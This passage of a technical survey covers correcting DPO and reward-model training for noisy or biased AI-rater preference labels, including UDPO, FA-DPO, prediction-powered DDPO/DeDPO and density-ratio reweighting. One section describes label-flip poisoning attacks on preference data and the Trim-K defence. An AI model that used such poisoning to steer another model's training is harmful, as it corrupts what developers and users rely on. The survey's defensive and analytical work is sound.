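This loss equals the negative logarithm of the adjusted probability, up to a constant. It is called the unbiased reward model (URM) loss when applied to a reward model, and unbiased direct preference optimization (UDPO) when applied to a policy.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered this likelihood and set it aside because its average over random flips differs from the clean DPO loss. With the correct $\varepsilon$ and enough data, however, the two losses have the same minimum, at the log-odds of $g$. "Unbiased" refers to the loss in the earlier paper and to the solution in the later one.

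UDPO and robust DPO handle suspicious labels very differently. In UDPO, the loss on a recorded label never exceeds $\log(1/a)$, which is 0.41 at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, and its gradient approaches zero when the policy strongly favors the other response. The largest gradient weight is $(1-\sqrt a)/(1+\sqrt a)$, or about 0.10 at the same $\varepsilon$, compared with 2 to 3 for robust DPO. Wang and colleagues therefore also test α-UDPO, which multiplies the loss by a constant to restore the maximum weight to 1. Training with UDPO relies mostly on pairs that the policy does not clearly separate and discounts labels that contradict the policy. This helps if those labels are random mistakes, but if the policy has already learned a rater's preference for long answers, the discounted labels may be the correct ones.

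The true flip rate can't be observed, so the researchers tune the assumed rate, $a$. They prove that setting $a$ too high does no harm, even when the noise varies between pairs, as long as $a$ is at least the highest true rate. The proof also assumes that the true preference probability is always 1, which means that everyone agrees on every pair and all disagreement in the labels is noise. If people do disagree, overestimating the noise is harmful. Suppose $g = 0.7$ and no labels flip. Assuming a rate of 0.2 gives a fitted probability of $(0.7-0.2)/0.6 \approx 0.83$, and assuming 0.3 or more gives an infinite margin.

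To test the losses, Wang and colleagues flipped 0, 20 or 40% of the labels in a dialogue dataset and a summarization dataset, tuned every method, and had GPT-5 compare the results with the fine-tuned starting model. The averages over all six conditions were:

| Win rate against the starting model (%) | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.4 | 65.9 |
| Conservative DPO | 70.7 | 63.6 |
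| IPO | 81.8 | 72.0 |
| Robust DPO | 84.7 | 74.5 |
| UDPO | 85.9 | 79.4 |

Flipped labels probably don't explain all of DPO's deficit. On summaries with no added flips, the Llama model reached 86.3% with UDPO and 72.2% with DPO, but it reached 86.5% with IPO, which assumes no flip rate. The researchers also used each reward model to pick the best of 20 responses. On the Llama model, URM averaged 79.4%, compared with 75.5% for the standard loss and 75.7% for the reward-model version of robust DPO.

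### Flip rates that depend on the pair

AI raters err more on some kinds of pair than on others, so a single rate is unrealistic. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the rate vary. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), gives each pair its own rate $\varepsilon_x$ in the adjusted likelihood:

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_x\,(1-\sigma(m))\big].$$

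If the rate is the same for every pair, this loss has the same minimum as UDPO. If $\varepsilon_x$ exceeds one half, the gradient reverses, and training raises the probability of the response that the label rejected.

A logistic regression estimates the rate from three properties of the two responses: their length, their log-probability under the policy and the reward the policy implies. It takes the average and the absolute difference of each, which makes six inputs. Xu and colleagues train this regression (the flip model) and the policy alternately on the same noisy labels. They update the flip model first during a warm-up phase, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize errors.

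The paper has one theorem about the policy's loss and one about the flip model. If the flip rates are correct, the loss has the same minimum as DPO on clean labels. If the policy already predicts the true preference probabilities, the flip model converges quickly to the right parameters. Neither theorem shows that the policy and the flip model both become correct when trained together on noisy labels.

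The experiments suggest that it can when the true preferences are clear-cut. The researchers built a flip model from these features and reversed every pair to which it assigned a flip probability above 0.8, adjusting the model so that a chosen share of the data was reversed. The learner's own flip model could use only length. The chosen and rejected responses in one dataset, HH_Golden, are very easy to tell apart. With 40% of its labels reversed, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with FA-DPO ranked 98.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 62.0% for the best competitor.

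On UltraFeedback, a set of AI-labelled pairs, FA-DPO reached 70.8%, DPO 51.9% and robust DPO 47.7%, which is worse than guessing. A uniform correction can evidently make results worse when the errors are concentrated. The gain in generated text was smaller, with FA-DPO's win rate at 69.8% against 67.3% for the next-best method. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 68.5% against 56.1%.

Even exact pair-specific flip rates could not describe the length bias in the earlier worked example, where humans are indifferent ($g = 0.5$) and the rater picks the long answer 70% of the time, because such flips leave the labels evenly split for every value of $\varepsilon_x$.

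Describing the bias takes two rates. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the chance that a true preference for the short answer becomes a recorded preference for the long one, and $\varepsilon_1$ the chance of the reverse. The corrected label, counted as 1 for the long answer, is then

$$\frac{\hat Z - \varepsilon_0}{1 - \varepsilon_0 - \varepsilon_1}.$$

With $\varepsilon_0 = 0.4$ and $\varepsilon_1 = 0$, the rater picks the long answer 70% of the time, as in the example. A vote for the long answer still counts as 1, and a vote for the short one counts as −0.67, so the average returns to 0.5. However, the formula requires the two error rates, which AI labels do not reveal.

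### Label-flip attacks

Some developers may prefer to assume only a limit on the number of errors and nothing about their pattern. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who may flip any $K$ labels to steer the trained policy. The defender knows an upper limit on $K$ but has no clean labels.

Yang and colleagues' defence uses the fact that flipping a label changes a pair's loss by exactly the margin $m$. In a log-linear policy, $m$ is linear in the parameters, so the flip changes the gradient by a fixed vector, $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' features. The length of this vector, called the impact score, is the same whichever response the label favours, so the defender can compute every score before training. Trim-K discards the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and runs DPO on the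 rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps those pairs but gives them less weight, and gives the highest-scoring pair the least.

Let $S_K$ be the sum of the $K$ highest scores and $\delta$ the next-highest one. For any attack within the limit, the Trim-K gradient differs from the gradient of DPO on the full clean dataset by at most

$$\frac{K\delta + S_K}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

The first term comes from discarding good data, and the second from flips that remain after trimming. Dividing by the curvature of the loss gives a bound on the distance between the trained parameters, if training stays within a bounded region.

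Formally, this guarantee covers length bias or any other systematic error, because it allows every pattern of up to $K$ wrong labels, but it is too weak to help much against a biased rater. If all scores are equal and 30% of labels may be wrong, the bound is slightly larger than the largest gradient any single pair can produce. More data does not tighten the bound if the share of wrong labels stays the same. Plain DPO has a smaller bound of the same kind, $S_K/N$, so the explicit formula does not prove that trimming is an improvement. The paper notes that its stability theorem does not rank the methods.

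In the experiments, how much trimming helped depended on the attack. The researchers trained small log-linear policies on 160,000 pairs and flipped 30% of the labels. When the flips fell on the highest-scoring pairs, which Trim-K discards, the KL divergence from the clean policy was 0.018 with trimming and 0.155 without it. Against an attack aimed at a specific policy, the divergence was 0.118 with trimming and a quadratic penalty, and 0.130 with the penalty alone. With smaller attacks, the defence could do more harm than it prevented.

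### Guarding against a worst case

Distributionally robust training protects against a whole range of possible data distributions. In its textbook form, an imaginary opponent reweights the labelled pairs to make the loss as high as possible and pays a KL penalty, with weight $\tau$, for moving away from the recorded data. Solving the opponent's problem gives the loss

$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\ell/\tau}\right],$$

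where the average runs over the AI-labelled data. The expected loss on human labels is then at most this value plus $\tau$ times the KL divergence of the human-labelled distribution from the AI-labelled one. Without human labels, nobody knows how large that divergence is.

For a flexible policy, setting the slope to zero shows that worst-case training divides every fitted reward gap by $1 + 1/\tau$. With $\tau = 1$, this halves the length-biased rater's gap from 0.85 to 0.42, but it also halves the gaps that reflect genuine preferences. Raising the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ would have the same effect on the policy.

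The opponent puts the most weight on pairs with high loss, which are also the most likely to have flipped labels. A developer worried about flips would want to give these pairs less weight, and reversing the sign of $\tau$ in the formula does this. The fitted gaps are then divided by $1 - 1/\tau$, so they double at $\tau = 2$. Correcting for random flips therefore enlarges the gaps, while caution about an unknown population shrinks them.

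Dr.DPO, Wu and colleagues' distributionally robust method for preference data, did well in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. On Llama-3.2-3B it averaged 85.3%, slightly above robust DPO, and it had the best result on summaries with 40% of labels flipped, at 82.9% against UDPO's 77.2%. With 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, however, it beat DPO by less than half a percentage point.

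### What AI labels alone cannot settle

Suppose an AI rater picks the longer answer on 70% of pairs of a certain kind. It may be matching a population in which 70% of people prefer longer answers, or people may be indifferent and the rater biased toward length. The AI labels have the same distribution in both cases, however many the developer collects, so any method that uses only these labels trains the same policy in both.

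The human preference $g$ is non-identifiable from the observed $\tilde g$ alone, because for any $g$ strictly between 0 and 1, some rater bias $b$ produces the same $\tilde g$. A method without human labels has to rely on an assumption to choose among these combinations of $g$ and $b$.

A wrong assumption about the rater's errors can make the bias worse. If humans are indifferent and the developer treats the errors as random flips at a 20% rate, robust DPO and UDPO both raise the fitted probability from 0.70 to 0.83. The reward gap grows from 0.85 to 1.61, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy's odds change by a factor of nearly 10 million relative to the reference policy.

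Random flips at a constant rate $\varepsilon$ keep $\tilde g$ between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, so a rater that picks one response 95% of the time on some kind of pair cannot have a flip rate above 5%. This is only an upper limit, and a rate of zero fits the labels equally well. Finding the actual rate requires a further assumption, such as that humans agree unanimously on some pairs. Cross-validation on held-out AI labels measures only how well the policy predicts the rater. Tuning the flip rate by the win rate under a second AI rater makes the result depend on that rater's biases.

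Assuming a flip rate is safest when the developer created the flips, for instance by randomizing some labels to protect annotators' privacy, because the developer then knows the rate exactly. The assumption is also reasonable for position effects when responses are ordered randomly, because order has no bearing on quality and the developer can detect these errors by swapping the responses. For questions with a single correct answer, the assumption that everyone would agree is nearly true, although a rater may still make the same mistake on many similar questions. A developer has no comparable reason to treat a rater's preferences about length and style as errors, because people may partly share them.

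## Correcting the training loss with a small human-labelled sample

With human labels on a random sample of pairs, a developer can measure the AI rater's error instead of assuming its pattern. The rater labels the same pairs, and the average difference between its labels and the human labels estimates the bias to subtract.

### Prediction-powered inference on an average

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of answers, one long and one short in each, and wants to know how often people prefer the long one. An AI rater labels every pair, and human annotators label a random 1,000. The annotators pick the long answer on 52% of their pairs. The rater picks it on 71% of those pairs and on 70% of the other 9,000. The rater's figure is 19 points too high on the shared pairs, so the developer subtracts that from 70% and gets 51%.

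Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI). With $n$ human-labelled pairs and $N$ others, the estimate is

$$\frac1N \sum_{\text{AI only}} \hat Z_i \;-\; \frac1n \sum_{\text{both}} (\hat Z_i - Z_i).$$

The corrected loss is unbiased however poor the AI rater is. It adds and subtracts the average loss under the rater's labels, so the two terms cancel in expectation and leave the average loss under human labels.

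The annotators' own figure of 52% is also unbiased, so the only reason to prefer the corrected figure is its greater precision. The rater picked the long answer slightly more often on the human-labelled pairs than on the rest. This suggests that the random sample contained slightly too many pairs that favour long answers, so the correction subtracts one point. Statisticians call the difference between the rater's two rates a control variate, because it averages zero and is correlated with the sampling error.

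The variance of the corrected estimate is $\mathrm{Var}(\hat Z)/N + \mathrm{Var}(\hat Z - Z)/n$, compared with $\mathrm{Var}(Z)/n$ for human labels alone. The rater in the earlier example with two error rates records every preference for the long answer correctly, but records 40% of preferences for the short answer as preferences for the long one. It disagrees with people on 20% of pairs, always in the same direction, so $\mathrm{Var}(\hat Z - Z) = 0.16$, while $\mathrm{Var}(Z) = 0.25$. The correction reduces the standard error from 0.0158 to 0.0135. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 1,360 pairs.

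### DDPO and DeDPO

A training loss is also an average over pairs, so the same subtraction works for it. Two papers from 2026 apply it to DPO. Xia and colleagues call their version debiased direct preference optimization (DDPO). It takes the loss on the AI-labelled pairs and subtracts the gap between AI-labelled and human-labelled loss, measured where both labels exist:

$$L_{\text{DDPO}} = \frac1N \sum_{\text{AI only}} \ell(m_i, \hat Z_i) \;-\; \frac1n \sum_{\text{both}} \big[\ell(m_i, \hat Z_i) - \ell(m_i, Z_i)\big].$$

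DDPO also gives each human-labelled pair a weight, which equals 1 when the same model wrote both sets of responses.

Each bracket equals $(Z_i - \hat Z_i) \cdot m_i$ by the identity for swapping labels. A human-labelled pair therefore drops out of the loss when its two labels agree. When they disagree, it adds a term that is linear in the margin and pushes the policy towards the human's choice.

Pham and colleagues, whose debiased DPO (DeDPO) was built for image generators, average the AI-labelled loss over all the pairs, including those with human labels:

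$$L_{\text{DeDPO}} = \frac{1}{n+N} \sum_{\text{all}} \ell(m_i, \hat Z_i) \;+\; \frac1n \sum_{\text{both}} \big[\ell(m_i, Z_i) - \ell(m_i, \hat Z_i)\big].$$

Both losses are unbiased for any fixed policy. Let $L$ be the policy's expected loss with human labels and $\tilde L$ its expected loss with AI labels, over the same population of pairs. In each formula, the first term has expectation $\tilde L$ and the correction has expectation $L - \tilde L$, so their sum has expectation $L$.

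The proof requires the human-labelled pairs to be a random sample from the same population as the AI-labelled pairs. The same AI rater, with the same prompt, must also label both sets. The proof doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model or any property of the rater.

In the example, suppose the policy gives all 10,000 pairs the same margin $m$ for the long answer. The DDPO loss is then $\log(1+e^m) - 0.51\,m$, which is the ordinary DPO loss with the PPI estimate, 0.51, as the label. The fitted reward gap is 0.04, while the AI labels alone would give 0.85. DeDPO uses a label of 0.511 because its AI average includes the human-labelled pairs.

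*ABC-Align* writes this kind of correction as a family with a tuning weight $\lambda$:

$$L_\lambda = L_n + \lambda\,\big(\tilde L_N - \tilde L_n\big).$$

$L_n$ is the loss on the human labels, $\tilde L_n$ is the loss on the AI labels for the same pairs, and $\tilde L_N$ is the loss on the remaining AI-labelled pairs. The bracket has mean zero, so every fixed $\lambda$ gives an unbiased loss. Setting $\lambda = 0$ drops the AI labels. DDPO without its weights uses $\lambda = 1$, and DeDPO uses $\lambda = N/(n+N)$, which is 0.9 in the example. The two methods are nearly the same when human labels are rare, but when $n = N$, DeDPO gives the AI labels half the influence they have at $\lambda = 1$.

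### The correction as a change of label

DeDPO has an equivalent form that needs no separate correction term. In the sum over all pairs, a human-labelled pair has weight $1/(n+N)$ in the first term and $1/n$ in the second. Multiplying by $n+N$ and using the swapping identity gives

$$\log(1+e^m) - \left[\hat Z + \frac{n+N}{n}\,(Z - \hat Z)\right] m.$$

Pham and colleagues prove that this is ordinary DPO with the expression in square brackets as the target. Pairs without a human label keep $\hat Z$ as their target. If the AI labels are fixed, a developer can compute every target before training and leave the training code almost unchanged.

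With 1,000 human-labelled pairs and 9,000 others, the multiplier is 10. When the labels agree, the target is that label. When the person picked the first response and the rater the second, the target is $0 + 10 \times 1 = 10$. In the opposite case, it is $1 + 10 \times (-1) = -9$.

With these extreme targets, each human label represents ten pairs. If people pick the long answer half the time and the rater picks it 70% of the time, the human-labelled pairs have an average target of $0.7 + 10 \times (0.5 - 0.7) = -1.3$, and the other pairs have an average of 0.7. The average over all 10,000 pairs is $0.1 \times (-1.3) + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.5$, which matches the rate at which people pick the long answer.

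With soft labels, even a perfect rater produces targets outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose $g = 0.8$ and the rater's label is also 0.8. A human vote for the first response gives a target of $0.8 + 10 \times 0.2 = 2.8$, and a vote against it gives −7.2. These targets average 0.8 when 80% of the votes favour the first response, although neither equals 0.8.

### A loss with no lower bound

The proof of unbiasedness assumes that the policy is fixed in advance, but training selects the policy with the lowest loss on the sample. A flexible policy can therefore lower this loss by overfitting the correction.

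A target outside the range from 0 to 1 has no finite best margin, as with the corrected labels in robust DPO. For a target of 10, the slope $\sigma(m) - 10$ is between −10 and −9 at every margin, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. For a target of −9, the loss keeps falling as the margin becomes more negative.

Ordinary DPO with hard labels also has no finite best margin for a single pair, but its loss cannot go below zero and its gradient shrinks as the margin grows. At a margin of 5 in favour of the winner, the gradient weight is 0.007 with a hard label and 9.0 with a target of 10.

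Suppose the AI and human labels disagree on 200 of the 1,000 human-labelled pairs. If a policy moves the margins on these 200 pairs to 5 in the direction of the human choice and leaves all the others at zero, the average corrected loss over 10,000 pairs falls from 0.69 to −0.22, even though the policy has learned nothing about 98% of the data. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 5 means a change of 50 in the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. If each answer has 200 tokens, raising the probability of every token in one by 13% and lowering that of every token in the other by 12% is enough to produce this change. A large language model could probably memorize 200 adjustments of this size.

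DDPO has the same weakness more severely, because its human-labelled pairs contribute only terms that are linear in the margin, with no logarithm to offset them even partly. If the policy can change the margin on a single pair where the human and AI labels disagree, without affecting the AI-labelled pairs, the loss has no minimum.

The problem disappears when many pairs have to share a margin, because the policy can then fit only their average target. For the one-directional rater on pairs where people are indifferent, the corrected average from 100 human labels has a standard error of about 0.04 around 0.5, so it stays well inside the range from 0 to 1. With one human label, it is either 0.7 or −0.3, and a target of −0.3 has no finite best margin. A policy that can make finer distinctions between pairs therefore has fewer human labels to support each distinction.

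Clipping the targets to between 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem, because it turns 10 into 1 and −9 into 0, which gives every human-labelled pair its human label back. The method then becomes plain pooling, with a target of 0.68 in the example.

Limiting the margins restores a minimum. Pham and colleagues assume in their convergence theorem that every margin lies between $-M$ and $M$. A small $M$ rules out strong preferences, since $M = 2$ caps the preference probability at 0.88. Raising $M$ weakens the theorem, because its error bound grows as the minimum curvature $\sigma(M)(1-\sigma(M))$ shrinks, from 0.105 at $M = 2$ to 0.007 at $M = 5$. Even with the limit, the loss still favours extreme margins on pairs where the human and AI labels disagree, so a flexible policy would push those margins to the limit.

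A quadratic penalty on the margin has a similar drawback. Adding $m^2$ to each pair's loss stops the margin of the pair with target 10 from growing beyond about 4.5, but it also shrinks the margin of pairs with target 0.7 from 0.85 to 0.09.

Squaring the loss itself works somewhat better. The offline version of IPO that Xia and colleagues use as a baseline amounts to minimizing $(m - (2Z-1))^2$, up to scale. Because $(2Z-1)^2 = 1$, this loss is also linear in the label, so DeDPO's targets can be used with it. A target of 10 then has a finite best margin of 19, which is still far from the ordinary values of ±1. The change would not help in DDPO's form, because the squared terms cancel on the human-labelled pairs.

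Early stopping is the remedy closest to current practice. Xia and colleagues trained DDPO for two or three passes over the data. Pham and colleagues trained their smaller image model for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ and their larger one for 100 steps at $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Such short runs probably end before individual pairs reach extreme margins, so their success is not evidence that longer training would be safe.

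If the corrected loss on the training data becomes negative, the policy is fitting the noise in the correction, because the expected loss on human labels is never negative. Checking the ordinary DPO loss on a few held-out human labels would reveal this earlier.

The same correction has a longer history in semi-supervised classification, where a model learns from a few true labels and many guessed ones. Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei (2022) point out in *Don't fear the unlabelled* that most such methods minimize an estimate of the error that stays biased even with unlimited data. They removed the bias from methods including FixMatch, which trains a classifier on its own confident guesses. The debiased versions were competitive with the originals and produced better calibrated probabilities. Runaway margins would have ruined the calibration, so this is some evidence that deep networks can train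 on debiased losses. The result may not carry over to language models, which can adjust the probabilities of individual responses much more freely than a classifier with a few classes can.

### How much the AI labels should count

A corrected loss can be unbiased and still be no better than human labels alone. Pham and colleagues note that when the AI labels are completely wrong, their loss approaches the human-only loss in large samples. But poor AI labels still add noise, and $\lambda$ controls how much.

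The simplest case is an average in which people pick each response half the time, the rater does too, and the rater errs equally often in both directions. Let $A$ be the share of pairs on which the rater matches the human label. The correlation between the labels is then $\rho = 2A - 1$. With unlimited AI labels, the variance of the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{1}{4n}\left(1 - 2\lambda\rho + \lambda^2\right),$$

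compared with $1/(4n)$ for human labels alone. At $\lambda = 1$ the bracket is $2 - 2\rho$, which is below 1 only if $\rho$ exceeds one half. The untuned correction therefore beats human labels alone only if the rater agrees with people on more than 75% of pairs. Below that level, a developer would do better to throw the AI labels away.

PPI++, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also introduced in 2023, chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the variance. In this case the best value is $\lambda = \rho$, which makes the bracket $1 - \rho^2$. At 80% agreement, $\rho$ is 0.6 and each human label is worth $1/0.64 \approx 1.56$ human labels used alone. At 60% agreement, $\rho$ is 0.2 and each is worth $1/0.96 \approx 1.04$.

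| Agreement | Worth of a human label, λ = 1 | Best λ | Worth of a human label, best λ | Targets on disagreements, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 and 0 |
| 60% | 0.63 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.25 and −0.25 |
| 70% | 0.83 | 0.4 | 1.19 | 1.67 and −0.67 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 and −1 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 0.6 | 1.56 | 2.5 and −1.5 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 0.8 | 2.78 | 5 and −4 |

The last column shows that tuning also makes the loss less extreme. For a general $\lambda$, the loss on a human-labelled pair is ordinary DPO with target $(Z - \lambda \hat Z)/(1-\lambda)$ and weight $(1-\lambda)/n$. When the human and AI labels disagree, DeDPO's $\lambda$ of 0.9 gives targets of 10 and −9, while a $\lambda$ of 0.6 gives 2.5 and −1.5. At extreme margins, these pairs still pull with strength $\lambda/n$, so tuning weakens the pull but removes it only at $\lambda = 0$.

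The gains are smaller when the supply of AI labels is finite. With 1,000 human-labelled pairs, 9,000 pairs labelled only by AI, and 80% agreement between AI and human labels, the best $\lambda$ is 0.54, which makes the human labels as informative as about 1,480 used alone. DeDPO makes them equivalent to about 1,220, and untuned DDPO to about 1,100. DeDPO breaks even with using only the human labels at 75% agreement, however many AI labels there are, but DDPO's break-even point rises to about 78% in this case.

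The untuned correction works better with soft labels. If the rater is calibrated and AI labels are unlimited, the best $\lambda$ is exactly 1, so the untuned correction never does worse than human labels alone. Suppose $g$ is 0.8 on half the pairs and 0.2 on the other half, and the rater reports these probabilities exactly. Each human label is then worth 1.56 human labels used alone. Hard labels that match people on 80% of pairs give the same gain, but only if $\lambda$ is tuned. The remaining noise comes from disagreement among people, which even a perfect rater cannot predict. A developer who rounds a calibrated rater's probabilities to hard labels therefore needs to tune $\lambda$.

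In practice, the developer has to estimate the best $\lambda$ from the human-labelled pairs. In large samples, doing so never makes the variance higher than with human labels alone. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, where they estimate a separate weight for each pair of models. They study the ranking of finished models, but the argument about $\lambda$ is the same.

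With small samples, however, PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone unless the correlation exceeds a threshold that depends on the sample size, according to a proof by Mani and colleagues (2025) cited in *ABC-Align*. The simple case shows roughly why. At 60% agreement, perfect tuning lowers the variance by 4%, but using an estimate of $\rho$ from $n$ separate labels adds about $0.96/n$ back, which cancels the gain at about 24 labels.

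During training, pairs affect the parameters by different amounts, so the relevant correlation is between the gradients that the human and AI labels produce. This correlation changes as the policy changes. PP-SSL (Shoham et al., 2025) therefore corrects the gradient of each batch and adjusts $\lambda$ as training proceeds.

On one reward-modelling task, *ABC-Align* found that this adjustment gave a held-out accuracy of about 0.64, compared with 0.67 for the best fixed value, which was near 0.6. A developer could therefore reasonably try a few fixed values first. The extra computation is small because the gradients for the human and AI labels on a pair are multiples of the same vector.

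*PPI-SVRG* (2026) combines the correction with a standard technique for reducing noise in gradient descent. The quality of the AI predictions determines the error at which training levels off, but not how fast training gets there.

### Accepting some bias

No choice of $\lambda$ lets AI labels replace human labels entirely. At 80% agreement, the variance cannot fall below 64% of the human-only variance, however many AI labels the developer adds. *ABC-Align* proves that a lower limit of this kind, proportional to $1/n$, holds for every member of the $\lambda$ family unless the gradients from the two kinds of label are perfectly correlated.

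Its remedy is to give up exact unbiasedness. With plentiful AI labels, the method amounts to a weighted average of the tuned correction, with weight $\omega$, and the raw AI-labelled gradient, with weight $1-\omega$. If $B$ is the rater's bias and $V$ is the variance of the tuned correction, the error is smallest at

$$\omega = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + V}.$$

With 100 human labels and 80% agreement, $V$ is about 0.0016. If the rater picks the long answer 70% of the time where people are indifferent, $B$ is 0.2 and $\omega$ is 0.96, so the method is almost the same as PPI++. If the rater picks the long answer 52% of the time, $B$ is 0.02 and $\omega$ is 0.2, so the method relies mostly on the raw AI labels and its mean squared error is a fifth of that of PPI++.

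However, a developer does not know $B$. With 100 human labels, the standard error of the corrected average is 0.04, so a bias of 0.02 cannot be reliably distinguished from no bias. *ABC-Align* estimates the required quantities during training from separate halves of each human-labelled batch, and these estimates are noisy when there are few human labels.

The remaining bias is also systematic, unlike the noise it replaces. At $\omega = 0.2$, it is 0.016 in the preference probability, which multiplies the policy's odds by about 1.9 at $\beta = 0.1$. A sampling error of 0.04 would change the odds by a factor of about 5, but it could go in either direction and would differ between kinds of pair. Accepting some bias to reduce noise improves average accuracy, but it is less attractive to a developer who mainly wants to keep a known preference for length or flattery out of the model.

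### Why the rater must not learn from the same human labels

Every version of the correction assumes that the AI rater errs in the same way on the human-labelled pairs as on the other pairs, and training the rater on the human-labelled pairs breaks this assumption.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a rater on the 1,000 human-labelled pairs until it reproduces 98% of their labels. On new pairs, it still picks the long answer 70% of the time where people are indifferent, so its true bias is 20 points. The bias measured on the 1,000 pairs is at most 2 points, because the rater disagrees with the human labels on only 2% of them. If it had memorized every label, the correction would be zero. The corrected estimate therefore stays at 68% or above, and the training loss doesn't show that the correction has failed.

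The standard protection is sample splitting, which uses some human labels to train the rater and others to measure its error. Pham and colleagues observe that this works in theory but noticeably weakens both the rater and the trained model when human labels are scarce. To waste fewer labels, the developer can use cross-fitting, which divides them into, say, five parts and trains five raters, each on four of the parts. Each rater labels the part it was not trained on, and the remaining pairs get the average of all five raters' labels. This requires five training runs, but every human label helps to measure the error.

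Self-training, in which the model being trained supplies the AI labels, has the same flaw. *Doubly-Robust Self-Training* (Zhu et al., 2023) used it for image classification, with the same loss as DeDPO. The loss is called "doubly robust" because its expected value is correct if either the AI labels or the estimated probability that a pair receives a human label is correct. A developer who chooses at random which pairs humans label knows this probability, so the expected loss is correct however bad the AI labels are. The guarantee does not cover an AI rater that has memorized the human labels, because its errors on those pairs no longer represent its errors on the others.

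Pham and colleagues tested both kinds of rater and measured image quality with PickScore, an automatic preference score. On one dataset, replacing DPO with DeDPO raised the score by 0.05 and 0.02 for the two image models when each model labelled its own pairs. The gains were larger, 0.20 and 0.22, when a separate vision-language model labelled the pairs, which fits the theory. But on a second dataset, every change was between −0.03 and +0.05, and the separate rater had no consistent advantage.

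A pretrained rater avoids the problem only if it has not learned from the human labels in some other way. Using these labels to choose the rater's prompt is a mild form of training. If 20 prompts all have a true agreement rate of 75% with human labels, the best-scoring one will match about 83 of 100 sampled labels by luck, and the correction will understate the rater's errors. Public preference datasets are also risky because the rater's developer may have trained it on them. Newly collected human labels avoid both problems if they are set aside until the rater and its prompt are final.

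## Reweighting when the human labels come from other responses

A developer may take the human labels from a public dataset of an older model's responses. Xia and colleagues give the example of WebGPT, a 2021 dataset of answers that a model wrote using a web browser. If the rater's error on those responses differs from its error on the AI-labelled ones, unweighted DDPO subtracts the wrong error.

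Suppose the rater is biased only on uneven pairs, where one response is much longer than the other. People are indifferent on these pairs, and the rater picks the longer response 70% of the time. Uneven pairs make up a share $q$ of the human-labelled set and a share $p$ of the AI-labelled set. If the policy gives them all a margin $m$ for the longer response, they contribute

$$p\,\big[\log(1+e^m) - 0.7\,m\big] + q \cdot 0.2\,m$$

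to the DDPO loss without weights. The minimum is at $\sigma(m) = 0.7 - 0.2\,q/p$, which is the correct 0.5 only if $q = p$. If the older model wrote answers of similar length, so that $q$ is 20% and $p$ is 60%, the fitted probability is 0.63 and two thirds of the bias remains. With the shares reversed it is 0.10, and the policy learns a strong preference for short answers that people do not have.

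Training on the human labels alone avoids this problem. The loss on uneven pairs is then $q\,[\log(1+e^m) - 0.5\,m]$, which is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.5 for any positive $q$. The mix of pairs affects human-only training only when the model cannot fit every kind of pair at once. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) study that case in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their reward model becomes less accurate as reinforcement learning moves the policy away from the responses people compared, and they reweight the old comparisons to compensate.

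### The density-ratio weight

Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the model that wrote the human-labelled responses and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ the one that wrote the AI-labelled responses. For a given prompt, the correction should average $(g - \tilde g)\,m$ over pairs from the new model. Multiplying and dividing by the old model's probabilities turns this into an average over pairs from the old model:

$$\sum_{y_1, y_2} \pi_{\text{new}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_2)\,(g - \tilde g)\,m = \sum_{y_1, y_2} \pi_{\text{old}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2)\; w\,(g - \tilde g)\,m,$$

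$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

DDPO multiplies each human-labelled pair's term in the correction by this $w$, so a pair that the new model would write three times as often as the old one counts three times. The weights average 1 over the old data because they only move probability between pairs. In the example with $q = 20\%$ and $p = 60\%$, uneven pairs need an average weight of 3 and the others need an average weight of 0.5.

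The formula assumes that one model wrote both responses independently. If a dataset always pairs a response from model A with one from model B, the denominator has to use the probability of each response under the model that wrote it.

### Computing or estimating the ratio

When both models are available, the developer can calculate the weights without generating any text. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, so a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. For each human-labelled pair, the developer runs both responses through both models, subtracts one model's log-probability from the other's for each response, adds the two differences and takes the exponential. The calculation has to use the original sampling settings, such as the temperature, because they change the probabilities.

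Public datasets often make this impossible. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* that the responses may come from an unknown model or a mixture of models. They then estimate the generating model by supervised fine-tuning on the responses. Xia and colleagues use sample splitting for this step.

Small errors in the estimated model become large errors in the weights. If the model's probability for each token is wrong by 1%, always in the same direction, the ratio for a 200-token response is wrong by a factor of 7, and the weight for a pair of such responses by a factor of about 50. Xia and colleagues' bound on DDPO's suboptimality gap includes the root-mean-square error of the weights, multiplied by the square root of the rate at which the human and AI labels disagree. Errors in the weights are therefore less harmful when the AI rater is more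 accurate.

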